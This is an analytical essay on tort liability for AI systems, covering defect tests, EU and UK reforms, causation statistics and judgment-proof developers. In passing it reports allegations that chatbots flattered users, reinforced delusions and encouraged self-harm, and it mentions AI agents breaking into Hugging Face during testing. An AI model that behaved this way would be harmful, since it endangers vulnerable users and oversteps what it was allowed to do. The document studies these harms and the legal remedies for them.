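Suppose a company sells a driving system that has 2 serious crashes per 10 million miles, compared with 5 for human drivers. On a clear afternoon, a three-month-old car with this system drives into a fire engine parked with its lights flashing and injures a firefighter. The sensors were working, nobody had modified the car, and the engineers cannot say why the model failed to brake. Nobody knows of a better design at a reasonable price.

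The firefighter would have a strong claim under the malfunction doctrine. A car that drives itself into a large, brightly lit obstacle has probably failed because of a defect, and the car's age and condition make other causes unlikely. The company would cite *Black* and argue that occasional crashes are a known risk of its system. But electrical therapy can cause burns even when it works properly, and it is hard to argue that a car was driving properly when it hit a parked fire engine.

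The firefighter would probably lose under the risk-utility test, because she has no safer design to offer. She would probably win under the consumer expectations test, because most people would expect a self-driving car to stop for a fire engine, however good its overall record.

Suppose the same system hits a child who runs out from between parked cars, and a second sensor costing $400 would have detected him in time. Across all driving, the sensor would reduce serious crashes from 2 to 1.5 per 10 million miles. Over a car's lifetime of 150,000 miles, that prevents an average of 0.0075 serious crashes. If each does $1 million of harm, the sensor is worth $7,500 per car, far more than it costs. The child would have a strong claim under the risk-utility test. But careful drivers sometimes hit children who run into the road, so the crash is weak evidence of a defect, and consumers may not expect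 the car to avoid every such accident.

| | Hits a parked fire engine, no better design known | Hits a child who runs out, $400 sensor would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction doctrine | Defect likely | Defect unlikely |
| Risk-utility test | Defect unlikely | Defect likely |
| Consumer expectations test | Defect likely | Uncertain |

The system's safety record does not settle either claim. The system has 2 serious crashes per 10 million miles, compared with 5 for human drivers, but the malfunction doctrine concerns how this car failed, and the risk-utility test compares the system with a better system, not with a human driver. The record would matter more if someone argued that the company should not have sold the system at all, because the alternative would then be human driving.

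### The perfection tax

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in July 2026 that the Third Restatement's approach to malfunctions would have a perverse effect on AI. The Restatement treats malfunctions like manufacturing defects, as departures from what the manufacturer evidently intended, because nearly all malfunctions in physical goods come from such defects.

This works for an airbag. Its manufacturer intends it to inflate when its sensors detect certain physical triggers. If it does so and the passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned. But developers usually give AI safeguards goals such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". The intended result is safety itself, so every crash or harmful answer a safeguard fails to prevent departs from the developer's intention. The developer would be strictly liable for each one, however well designed the safeguard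 and however unavoidable the failure. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax".

A strict-liability supporter such as Shavell might not object to the tax itself, since it makes the company bear the harm that remains after it has taken care. The tax's effect on the choice between safer and more dangerous options is more worrying. Suppose each serious crash costs $1 million. A company that pays for both of its crashes per 10 million miles owes 20 cents a mile. If courts find human drivers at fault in only one of their five crashes over the same distance, human driving carries liability of 10 cents a mile, and the more dangerous option looks cheaper. If courts find them at fault in four of the five, human driving carries 40 cents a mile, and the safer system keeps its advantage. The problem's size therefore depends on how often the people AI replaces escape liability.

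The tax could also fall on the wrong developers. If a chatbot with a content filter gives a dangerous answer, the filter has malfunctioned, but a chatbot with no filter may have behaved exactly as its developer intended. The victim could still argue that leaving out the filter was a design defect, but that is harder to prove.

Geistfeld proposes returning to what he considers the original meaning of section 402A. He argues that the section rests on a kind of warranty, a promise of safe performance that the law attaches to a product whatever the contract says. A product falls short of this warranty when it performs more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers adequately warned of the remaining dangers do not expect perfection, so an accident would not by itself prove a malfunction.

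The diagnosis depends on how courts describe a developer's intention. A court could decide that the company in the example intended to make crashes rarer rather than eliminate them. *Black* shows that judges can refuse to treat a known risk as a malfunction. Section 3 also refers to how such accidents ordinarily happen and does not mention intention.

If warnings lower what consumers expect, this solution gives developers a reason to warn about everything. The firefighter never read the car's manual, and it would be strange if a sentence in it reduced her claim. The solution also works less well where expectations are unsettled. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes malfunction cases as those in which consumers have clear expectations of how a product should perform. People have such expectations about cars and fire engines, but probably not about how a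 chatbot should respond after months of conversation with a lonely teenager.

### Whether opacity is the main difficulty

Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability*, a draft published in February 2026, that the law is already well equipped for opaque systems because courts can often apply rules that depend on outcomes. A court can assess whether a company behaved reasonably, whether a product's design was defective, or whether a statement was defamatory, without reconstructing the AI's decision process.

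Abraham and Sharkey think it will be harder to decide which rule to apply to which use of AI. Over the centuries, the common law has moved from many special rules towards a nearly uniform standard of care. But they doubt that one rule will work for all AI, whether courts treat it as a product, as a service subject only to negligence, or as something immune from liability, as internet platforms often are for what their users post. They propose using negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on the setting and type of harm.

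They seem right about most of the examples so far, including OpenAI's decision to resume its tests and the crash into the fire engine. But opacity is still a problem when a claimant needs to prove an alternative design that nobody has built, or when it is unclear whether the AI caused the harm at all. Different rules for different uses would also create disputes over which rules apply, because a single model might give medical advice, book a taxi and write a defamatory email.

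In October 2024, the American Law Institute's council approved a project on civil liability for AI, led by Geistfeld. Too few cases had been decided for a Restatement, so the project will produce "Principles". The Institute addresses these mainly to legislatures, agencies and private organisations, but also to courts when an area of law is very new (American Law Institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024)).

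The project, which has Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale as a second reporter, covers only bodily injury and property damage (American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*). It would cover the firefighter, but probably not Hugging Face's costs or a rejected mortgage applicant. Geistfeld lists opacity among the hard questions, along with the number of companies that build a system and the wide range of uses for a single model. In May 2026 he compared proving causation in AI cases to problems courts already face with medicines and toxic substances, where the evidence is often statistical (Ballard Spahr's *Today’s Podcast Episode* (2026)). The Institute scheduled a meeting on a preliminary draft for 30 October 2026, so courts will probably decide many cases before the final version appears.

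### Whether AI is a product

These tests all assume that what failed was a product. Courts developed product liability for physical goods, but usually apply negligence to services. A driving system sold as part of a car fits easily within product liability, but a chatbot that people use through a website does not.

The best-known ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. Garcia claimed the app was defectively designed. The company replied that software is not a tangible good, so strict product liability could not apply (Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*).

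In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the design claim continue. She treated the app as a product so far as the claim concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. This distinction could be hard to apply to a language model, because its words are both its output and the alleged source of harm. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reads the ruling as rejecting the blanket argument that software cannot be a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reads it more narrowly, as leaving the question open. The narrower reading seems safer, since the judge was deciding only whether the case could go ahead.

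No court will now decide the question in that case, because the judge dismissed it in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). Fortune (2026) reports that Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, settled with several families on undisclosed terms, and that the court filings contained no admission of liability.

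The next rulings may come from California. On 3 February 2026, Judge Murphy (2026) ordered the coordination of lawsuits against OpenAI in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. There are 12 lawsuits, according to National Law Review. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. They blame its "sycophantic design", meaning its tendency to agree with users, and say OpenAI released it without enough testing. These complaints concern general features of the product, so the claimants may not need to explain why ChatGPT produced any particular sentence.

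In a separate federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg claims that ChatGPT fed his delusions before he killed his mother and himself. On 13 April Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case on the ground that the family had already sued in state court (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). He did not address whether ChatGPT is a defective product.

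Claimants can sometimes win without establishing that software is a product. In 2023 a California judge held that social media platforms were not products for product liability purposes, but allowed negligence claims against them to proceed. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in how they designed and ran their platforms (McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, describe both decisions). SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should still extend product liability to such platforms.

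Congress could also settle whether AI is a product. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let individuals and attorneys general sue developers under federal law (UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*). Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would rather leave such questions to judges, because legislation written for one technology tends to protect established companies and soon goes out of date. That concern is reasonable for detailed rules, but a short statute classifying AI as a product would still leave most questions to the courts.

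### Benavides v. Tesla

The largest test so far involved a car, which is clearly a product. In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

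In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

The claimants did not have to explain what happened inside Autopilot's neural networks. They challenged Tesla's choices, such as letting drivers use the system on roads it was not designed for, doing too little to keep them attentive, and giving them inadequate warnings. McGee admitted that he had not been watching the road, and had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic cruise control. This made it hard to argue that the crash alone proved a defect, so the case depended on whether a better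 design or better warnings would have prevented the crash.

Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups asked the court to overturn the verdict and reject any duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026)). If the court accepted that argument, claimants could struggle to prove a design defect in any new AI product, because few safeguards for it would be standard yet.

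The attorneys general of the same three states also want the court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). If the court based the limit on Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive award would fall from $200 million to about $128 million.

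## Proving defect and causation when nobody can look inside

The claimants in *Benavides* could identify the car that hit them, but people harmed by other AI systems may struggle to prove that the system played any part in their injury. Strict liability does not solve this problem, because claimants must still prove causation and, in product cases, a defect. The European Union has rewritten its product liability law to make both easier to prove, and the Law Commission of England and Wales proposed similar changes in October 2026.

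### What the European directive covers

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive. It applies to products put on the market after 8 December 2026, and the old rules still govern earlier ones. It is unclear how courts will treat a model released before that date and changed every few weeks since.

The new directive counts software as a product, even when a company gives it away. It exempts only free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. American courts, by contrast, still disagree about whether software is a product. Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) mentions an online gambling app that counted as a product in one state but not in another.

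A directive sets the results that national law must achieve, so claimants sue under their own country's legislation. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass that legislation. If a state is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but a claimant cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company. She may be able to claim compensation from the state instead.

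A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer expectations test. Courts consider all the circumstances, including whether the product keeps learning after its release. If a product is meant to prevent harm, they also consider whether it failed to do so. Counting such failures could impose something like Geistfeld's perfection tax on safety filters, although failure is only one factor among several.

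The blog describes the work of Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University, who argues that AI does not fit the way defects are usually assessed because it has "behavior" rather than the static condition of a traditional product. This is probably not a serious problem when everyone knows what safe behaviour looks like, as with a car approaching a fire engine. A program that reads medical scans is harder to judge, because few patients know how many tumours it should find.

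The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. People can also recover financial losses that result from these harms, such as wages lost after an injury. But only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for professional data or for property used exclusively for work. Hugging Face could not have used the directive to recover the cost of the break-in. The rejected mortgage applicant could not use it either, because her loss does not result from any of the listed harms.

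### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present its evidence in a form that people can easily understand. Without that requirement, an AI company could comply by handing over billions of numbers.

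The directive also creates five rebuttable presumptions, meaning facts the court takes as proved unless the defendant disproves them. It does not specify how to rebut them, so the last column gives examples.

| What triggers the presumption | What the court presumes | How the company might rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Other evidence that the product was safe enough |
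| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | Proof that the breach made the product no less safe |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary or foreseeable use | Defect | Proof that someone had tampered with the product |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation | Proof that the harm would have happened anyway |
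| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect, causation or both are likely | Whatever was too difficult to prove but is likely | Tests showing that the product worked properly |

The presumption based on an obvious malfunction resembles the American malfunction doctrine, but it applies whether or not the product survived the accident. Under this presumption, Coates would not have lost merely because her car was still available for inspection.

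The presumption based on excessive difficulty is the most important one for opaque AI. According to the directive's preamble, a claimant suing over an AI system does not have to explain the system's particular characteristics to show that proof is too difficult. The claimant still has to show that a defect or causation is "likely", a word the directive does not define. If it means more likely than not, the presumption adds little in countries where that is already the ordinary standard of proof, but much more in countries such as Germany, where courts generally require near certainty.

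The presumption based on missing evidence may not apply to a company that never kept logs, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence the company has. The lack of logs could help the claimant show that proof is excessively difficult, but it does not make a defect likely.

### A missed tumour

Suppose a hospital in the EU uses an American company's program, released in 2027, to read chest scans. In March the program marks Elena's scan as clear, and the radiologist who checks it agrees. The following January, a new scan shows an advanced tumour, and specialists can now see a 12-millimetre spot on the March scan. Elena's treatment fails. Treatment fails for 20 in 100 patients who start at the earlier stage and 60 in 100 who start at the later one.

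Elena can sue the American company or the business that imported the program into the EU. The hospital might also count as a manufacturer if it had retrained the program on its own scans and substantially changed the program's risks. The company's terms of sale cannot limit Elena's compensation.

The two scans and a specialist's statement should be enough to make her claim plausible. The court orders the company to disclose its test results, which show that the program misses 5 per cent of spots this size on most scanners, but 20 per cent on the type the hospital uses.

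The program's failure to spot the abnormality is probably not an obvious malfunction, because good radiologists also miss some spots this small. But the test results may prove a defect without any presumption, since patients can reasonably expect the program to work on their hospital's scanner.

If the company had never compared scanners, Elena's expert could run the March scan through the program again. Suppose the program misses the spot every time, but finds it once the expert adjusts the image to look as if it came from another scanner. That experiment makes a defect likely, even though nobody can say what in the network causes the difference. The court could then presume a defect if it found direct proof excessively difficult.

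An untreated tumour is a typical result of a program that misses tumours, so the court presumes causation. The company replies that the program might have missed this spot on any scanner, and that earlier treatment might have failed anyway.

The statistics alone make this reply surprisingly strong. Of every 20 spots the program misses on this scanner, it would have missed 5 on other scanners, so there is a 75 per cent chance that the defect caused the miss. Of every 60 patients whose late treatment fails, 20 would have had the same result with early treatment, so there is a 67 per cent chance that the delay made the difference. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.75 × 0.67, or 50 per cent. Elena might therefore lose if she had to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, even though each step was likely.

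The expert's experiment also makes it nearly certain that the scanner problem caused the miss, which raises the overall probability to about 67 per cent. The presumption helps too, because the company has to prove that the harm would have happened anyway, and a 50 per cent chance is probably not enough.

Under the development-risk defence, a company can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the EU's highest court interpreted an earlier version of this defence as referring to the most advanced knowledge available, not the industry's usual practice.

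This defence would probably fail, because the company could have discovered the problem by testing the program on different scanners, even without knowing why it occurred. The company also remains in control of the program while it can supply updates, so it has to take account of what scientists learn during that time.

The defence is stronger when a failure appears only after an unusual combination of inputs that nobody had reason to try. A court would then have to decide whether a defect counts as discoverable if finding it would have taken a billion tests. Member states can exclude the defence for particular types of product if they have a good public-interest reason. Some states excluded it more broadly under the old directive and can keep those rules.

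### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Elena's claim against the company does not require proof of fault, but a claim that the hospital relied too heavily on the program probably would. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for fault-based claims over harm caused by AI. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, it would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof. A claimant who proved the defendant's fault would sometimes not have had to prove how that fault affected the system's output.

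This could have helped people whom the product directive leaves out. Without it, a rejected job applicant who could show that an employer had ignored warnings about flaws in its software would still struggle to prove that those flaws led to her rejection. The proposal could have made an existing right to compensation easier for her to use, but it would not have created a new one.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued about it in the European Parliament. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back.

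Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that people hold the manufacturer of an exploding phone charger liable rather than calling the charger innovative. Her comparison is a good argument for the product directive, which already treats AI much like a charger, but it does not show that the EU needs another law. Her proposal to extend liability to the development and testing of AI goes further than the directive, which mainly concerns products already on the market or in use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were still in testing. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

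Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main AI safety law, already provides a full set of rules. The Act can help claimants, since a court may presume that a product is defective if it breaches one of the Act's safety requirements. But parts of the Act are not yet in force, and Kokalari led Parliament's work on a package that weakened it and delayed a core part. Claimants cannot rely on a breach of those requirements until they apply. The Act also does little for someone whose claim falls outside the product directive and who cannot prove how the company's carelessness affected her.

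### The Law Commission's proposals

The United Kingdom left the EU before the new directive, so British claimants still rely on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old one. The Law Commission's *Product liability* notes that few courts have published judgments under the Act. The existing judgments suggest claimants struggle to prove defect and causation in complex technical cases. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) says clearer rules would help insurers price the risks of new technologies.

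On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, published its provisional proposals. Under these, the Act would cover software, AI systems and the design features of social media platforms. It would also cover the loss or corruption of data, and the proposals include a new framework for psychiatric harm. Producers would keep their existing defences, updated for digital products.

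Two proposals deal directly with opacity: a rebuttable presumption of defect and a mechanism for sharing the risk. Both would apply when a claimant faces "exceptional evidential difficulties".

Much would depend on how courts interpret "exceptional" difficulty. Most claims about neural networks might qualify if courts compare them with ordinary product cases, but few would if courts compare them with other AI cases. Courts would also need to know how much evidence a claimant must produce before they presume a defect. As with the directive, a standard of more likely than not would help her little, because English civil courts already use it.

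When neither side can settle whether a defect caused the harm, courts could divide the loss by reducing compensation to reflect the doubt. This seems fairer than letting a small difference in the evidence decide who bears the whole loss. But different judges could set quite different percentages on the same evidence, and defendants might offer low settlements while the law remained unclear.

The consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and the final report is due late that year, so the Act will not change soon. The government also plans to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, building on the review. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reports that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. Companies bear much of that kind of loss, and the proposals on defective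 products would probably do little to help them.

### The probability of causation

Even a perfect presumption of defect leaves a problem if people suffer the same harm without the product. Suppose doctors use a chart to choose doses of a blood thinner, and 10 in 10,000 patients have a serious bleed within a year. When an AI model chooses the doses for similar patients, 15 in 10,000 do. If *r*₀ is the risk without the model and *r*₁ the risk with it, the probability that the model caused a particular patient's bleed is

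(*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *r*₁ = (15 − 10) / 15 = one third.

For the probability that the model caused a patient's bleed to exceed 50 per cent, the model would have to more than double the risk. The calculation is the same for every patient with a bleed, so none of them can show that the model probably caused theirs. The developer therefore pays for none of the five bleeds that the model caused.

English judges have applied this threshold to products. In *XYZ v Schering Health Care* (2002), a group of women claimed that newer contraceptive pills had given them blood clots. Both sides accepted that the women could succeed only if the newer pills carried more than twice the risk of the older ones. The judge found that the risk was most likely about 1.7 times as high, which gives a probability of about 41 per cent that the newer pills' extra risk caused a given woman's clot, so the claims failed.

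The formula assumes that the product never prevents the harm it sometimes causes. This is doubtful for AI, which often replaces one set of mistakes with another. Suppose the model prevents 3 of the 10 bleeds that the chart would have led to, but causes 8 new ones. The total is still 15, but the model caused 8 of them, or 53 per cent. The formula can therefore underestimate the share of harm the model caused, and we can't work out by how much from overall accident rates alone.

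### What logs and reruns can prove

Individual records can sometimes solve this problem. Suppose the hospital's logs show that the model chose a higher dose than the chart for 2,000 of the 10,000 patients and the same dose for the other 8,000. At the ordinary rate of 10 bleeds in 10,000 patients, we would expect 2 bleeds among the patients given a higher dose and 8 among the rest. If there were 7 bleeds among those given a higher dose, the model probably caused 5 of them.

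A patient who received a higher dose than the chart would have given can now show a 71 per cent probability that the model caused her bleed, without anyone explaining how the model chose the dose. For a patient who received the dose the chart would have given, the probability is zero. The calculation assumes that the two groups were otherwise equally likely to bleed, and a developer would reply that the model gave higher doses to sicker patients. Experts could test this by comparing patients with similar medical histories.

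A chatbot's answer is harder to reconstruct, because many models generate text partly at random. Suppose a man says that a chatbot told him he could safely combine two drugs, but nobody saved the conversation. An expert enters the same question 1,000 times and gets the dangerous answer 300 times. A log of the conversation would prove what he read that day, whereas this result only makes his story believable.

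Reruns can also help show whether a defect caused the answer. If the released version gives the dangerous answer 300 times in 1,000, and the developer could have released one that gives it 100 times, the formula puts the probability that the safer version would have given the man a safe answer at (300 − 100) / 300, or 67 per cent.

A developer might respond with 10,000 reruns that produced no dangerous answer. The true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, about 300 in a million people who asked the question would get the dangerous answer. The man could be one of them, especially if his earlier messages made the answer more likely.

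To rerun a chatbot's answer, the company has to keep the version of the model, the full conversation, any hidden instructions, any web pages the model read and the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. Even then, small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can change the result.

### When a person makes the final choice

The radiologist who checked Elena's scan could also have found the tumour. Under the directive, her mistake does not reduce what the company owes Elena, although national law may let the company recover part of the money from the hospital. A company also remains fully liable to the victim if a hacker exploits a defect in its product.

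But these rules apply only if the defect helped to cause the harm. If the radiologist routinely ignored the program, a correct result would have changed nothing. Nobody can rerun the radiologist's decision with a different input, so she may be more opaque than the program. Still, if the hospital's records show that she ordered further tests nearly every time the program marked a spot, she would probably have done so for Elena.

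Users sometimes harm themselves after following a chatbot's advice. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to blame a defendant for someone else's free and informed choice, which they may treat as an intervening cause. But in *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), the House of Lords held the police liable when a man of sound mind hanged himself in a cell. The police knew that he might kill himself and had a duty to prevent it, so his decision was not a complete defence. The judges halved the damages because he was partly responsible.

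A developer whose chatbot encourages suicidal users could face a similar argument. The police were guarding one man they knew was at risk, whereas a developer may have millions of users and know little about most of them. The comparison is stronger if the user has told the chatbot about his plans. The directive lets courts reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person is also at fault, but it does not settle how much blame a distressed user should bear.

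### All-or-nothing and proportional compensation

Logs and reruns will not always show which patients a model has harmed. In the blood-thinner example, a court that cannot separate them has to choose between paying everyone, paying no one and paying everyone a share. Suppose each bleed costs a patient £300,000:

| | Risk rises from 10 to 15 in 10,000 | Risk rises from 10 to 25 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
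| Bleeds the model caused | 5 of 15 | 15 of 25 |
| Cost of those bleeds | £1.5 million | £4.5 million |
| Developer pays under all-or-nothing | £0 | £7.5 million |
| Developer pays in proportion to probability | £1.5 million | £4.5 million |

All-or-nothing compensation makes the developer pay too little for a small increase in risk and too much for a large one. Proportional compensation makes the developer pay for exactly the harm it causes, which gives it the right incentive to take precautions. This is less satisfactory for the patients. With the smaller increase in risk, all 15 get £100,000, although five should have received £300,000 and the other ten nothing.

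English courts have mostly kept the all-or-nothing rule in medical cases. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, which delayed his cancer treatment by nine months. His chance of surviving ten years without the disease fell from 42 to 25 per cent. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three to two, because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. Under this rule, an AI system that misses many hard-to-treat cancers could cause a great deal of harm without its developer having to pay anyone. French courts, by contrast, can compensate people for a lost chance.

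The House of Lords made an exception to the ordinary rule in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Scientists could not show which exposure had caused it. The court held that each worker could succeed by showing that an employer had materially increased the risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the court limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, but Parliament soon made every responsible employer liable for the full amount in mesothelioma cases.

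Extending *Fairchild* to AI would help the blood-thinner patients, but judges have kept the exception narrow. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby lost most of his sight after doctors gave him too much oxygen. Several natural conditions could also have caused the injury, and the House of Lords refused to assume that the oxygen was the cause. A bleed that might come from an AI model's dose or from the patient's illness looks more like *Wilsher* than *Fairchild*. A risk-sharing mechanism would probably make the most difference in such cases.

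Market-share liability deals with uncertainty about who made the harmful product. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone, during pregnancy, and Sindell said it had given her cancer. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not identify which one had made the DES her mother took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a percentage of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved it could not have made the DES her mother took.

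Market-share liability would not help the blood-thinner patients, who know which model chose their doses but not whether it caused their bleeds. It is also a poor fit for most AI products, because the DES companies used the same formula, while AI models differ in how often they fail. It might work if many companies sold copies of one open model and nobody had recorded which copy a victim had used. Even then, a company that added good safeguards should not have to pay the same share as one that added none.

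### Whether presumptions reward explainable design

Supporters of presumptions may hope to encourage companies to build systems that people can understand. A company that cannot explain its system's decision may have to pay for a false claim that an explanation could have rebutted.

Suppose a company faces 100 claims, each for €200,000, and the evidence suggests a 60 per cent chance of a defect in each. A court presumes a defect in all of them. If the system is opaque, the company cannot rebut any of the presumptions and pays €20 million. An explainable system would let the company show that 40 of the claims are wrong, and it would pay €12 million.

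But explanations also help claimants. Suppose the evidence in each of 100 other claims suggests only a 40 per cent chance of a defect. The opaque company pays nothing because that chance is too low. The explainable company has to disclose evidence that proves 40 of the claims, so it pays €8 million. Across all 200 claims, both companies pay €20 million. A presumption therefore rewards explainable design only when most of the claims are strong enough to trigger it. Proportional compensation would favour neither design, because the opaque company would also pay €12 million for the first group and €8 million for the second.

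Companies may find it cheaper to rebut presumptions with tests and logs than with explanations. If a company can show that its program found the same tumour in 1,000 varied copies of a scan, it has good evidence that the program works, even if nobody understands how. Presumptions will probably do more to encourage this kind of testing than to encourage explainable design.

A legislature that specifically wanted explainable systems could presume a defect in opaque ones even when the evidence suggested only a 30 per cent chance of one. The company with the opaque system would then pay €40 million for the 200 claims, half of it for harm that no defect had caused. Some companies might respond by choosing systems that are easier to explain but less accurate. For diagnosing strokes, the citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry preferred a more accurate system even if it was harder to explain.

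## When the loss exceeds what the defendant can pay

A claimant who proves a defect and causation still gets no more than the defendant and its insurers can pay. Limited assets also weaken the incentive to prevent harm, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Economists call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the full damages.

### How limited assets weaken liability

Suppose an AI company with assets of $10 billion runs a system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. Society's expected loss is $100 million a year. The company would be bankrupt after paying $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year. A precaution costing $50 million a year would remove the risk. Society would gain $50 million a year from it, but the company would lose $40 million. The company therefore refuses, even under strict liability and even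 if every victim could prove causation. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company had at least $50 billion to lose.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models this situation. If care costs *x*, the probability of an accident is *p*(*x*) and the harm is *h*, the socially best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A company whose assets *y* are smaller than *h* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead, so harm beyond *y* doesn't affect how much it spends on care. For example, if a company with $10 billion in assets runs a system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, society's expected loss is $10 billion a year and the company's is $10 million.

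The company will also run systems that it should leave switched off. Suppose no precaution exists and the system earns $60 million a year. Running it causes society a net loss of $40 million a year on average, but the company expects to gain $50 million a year.

Shavell found that this problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, which weakens the case for strict liability when losses could be enormous. Suppose the only available precaution costs $8 million a year and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it cuts the company's expected loss from $10 million to $5 million. That saves less than the precaution costs, so the company doesn't buy it. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution owes nothing if the accident happens anyway, so it saves the full $10 million and spends the $8 million. This works only if a court would recognise the precaution and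 check whether the company took it, which is hard when nobody understands the system.

A judgment-proof company also has less reason to buy insurance. Full cover for the $100 billion loss would cost at least $100 million a year, and nine-tenths of that would pay for losses its victims would otherwise bear. Shavell found that, under strict liability, a company indifferent to risk would buy no cover, while a cautious one would buy it only if its assets exceeded a certain level.

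### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, the chatbot company that Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Other families had accused it of showing their children sexual content or encouraging suicide, self-harm or violence. It had agreed earlier that year to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

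The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*), but operating costs were high. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026 and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by August, according to the chief executive's declaration to the court, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It reported assets of $50 million to $100 million and had more than $50 million of debt (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*).

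At the auction in early December, a company called Smirks and Pangs won Character.AI's app, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the intellectual property and for some of Character.AI's legal claims (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The larger bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Both sales needed the bankruptcy court's approval, and the court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

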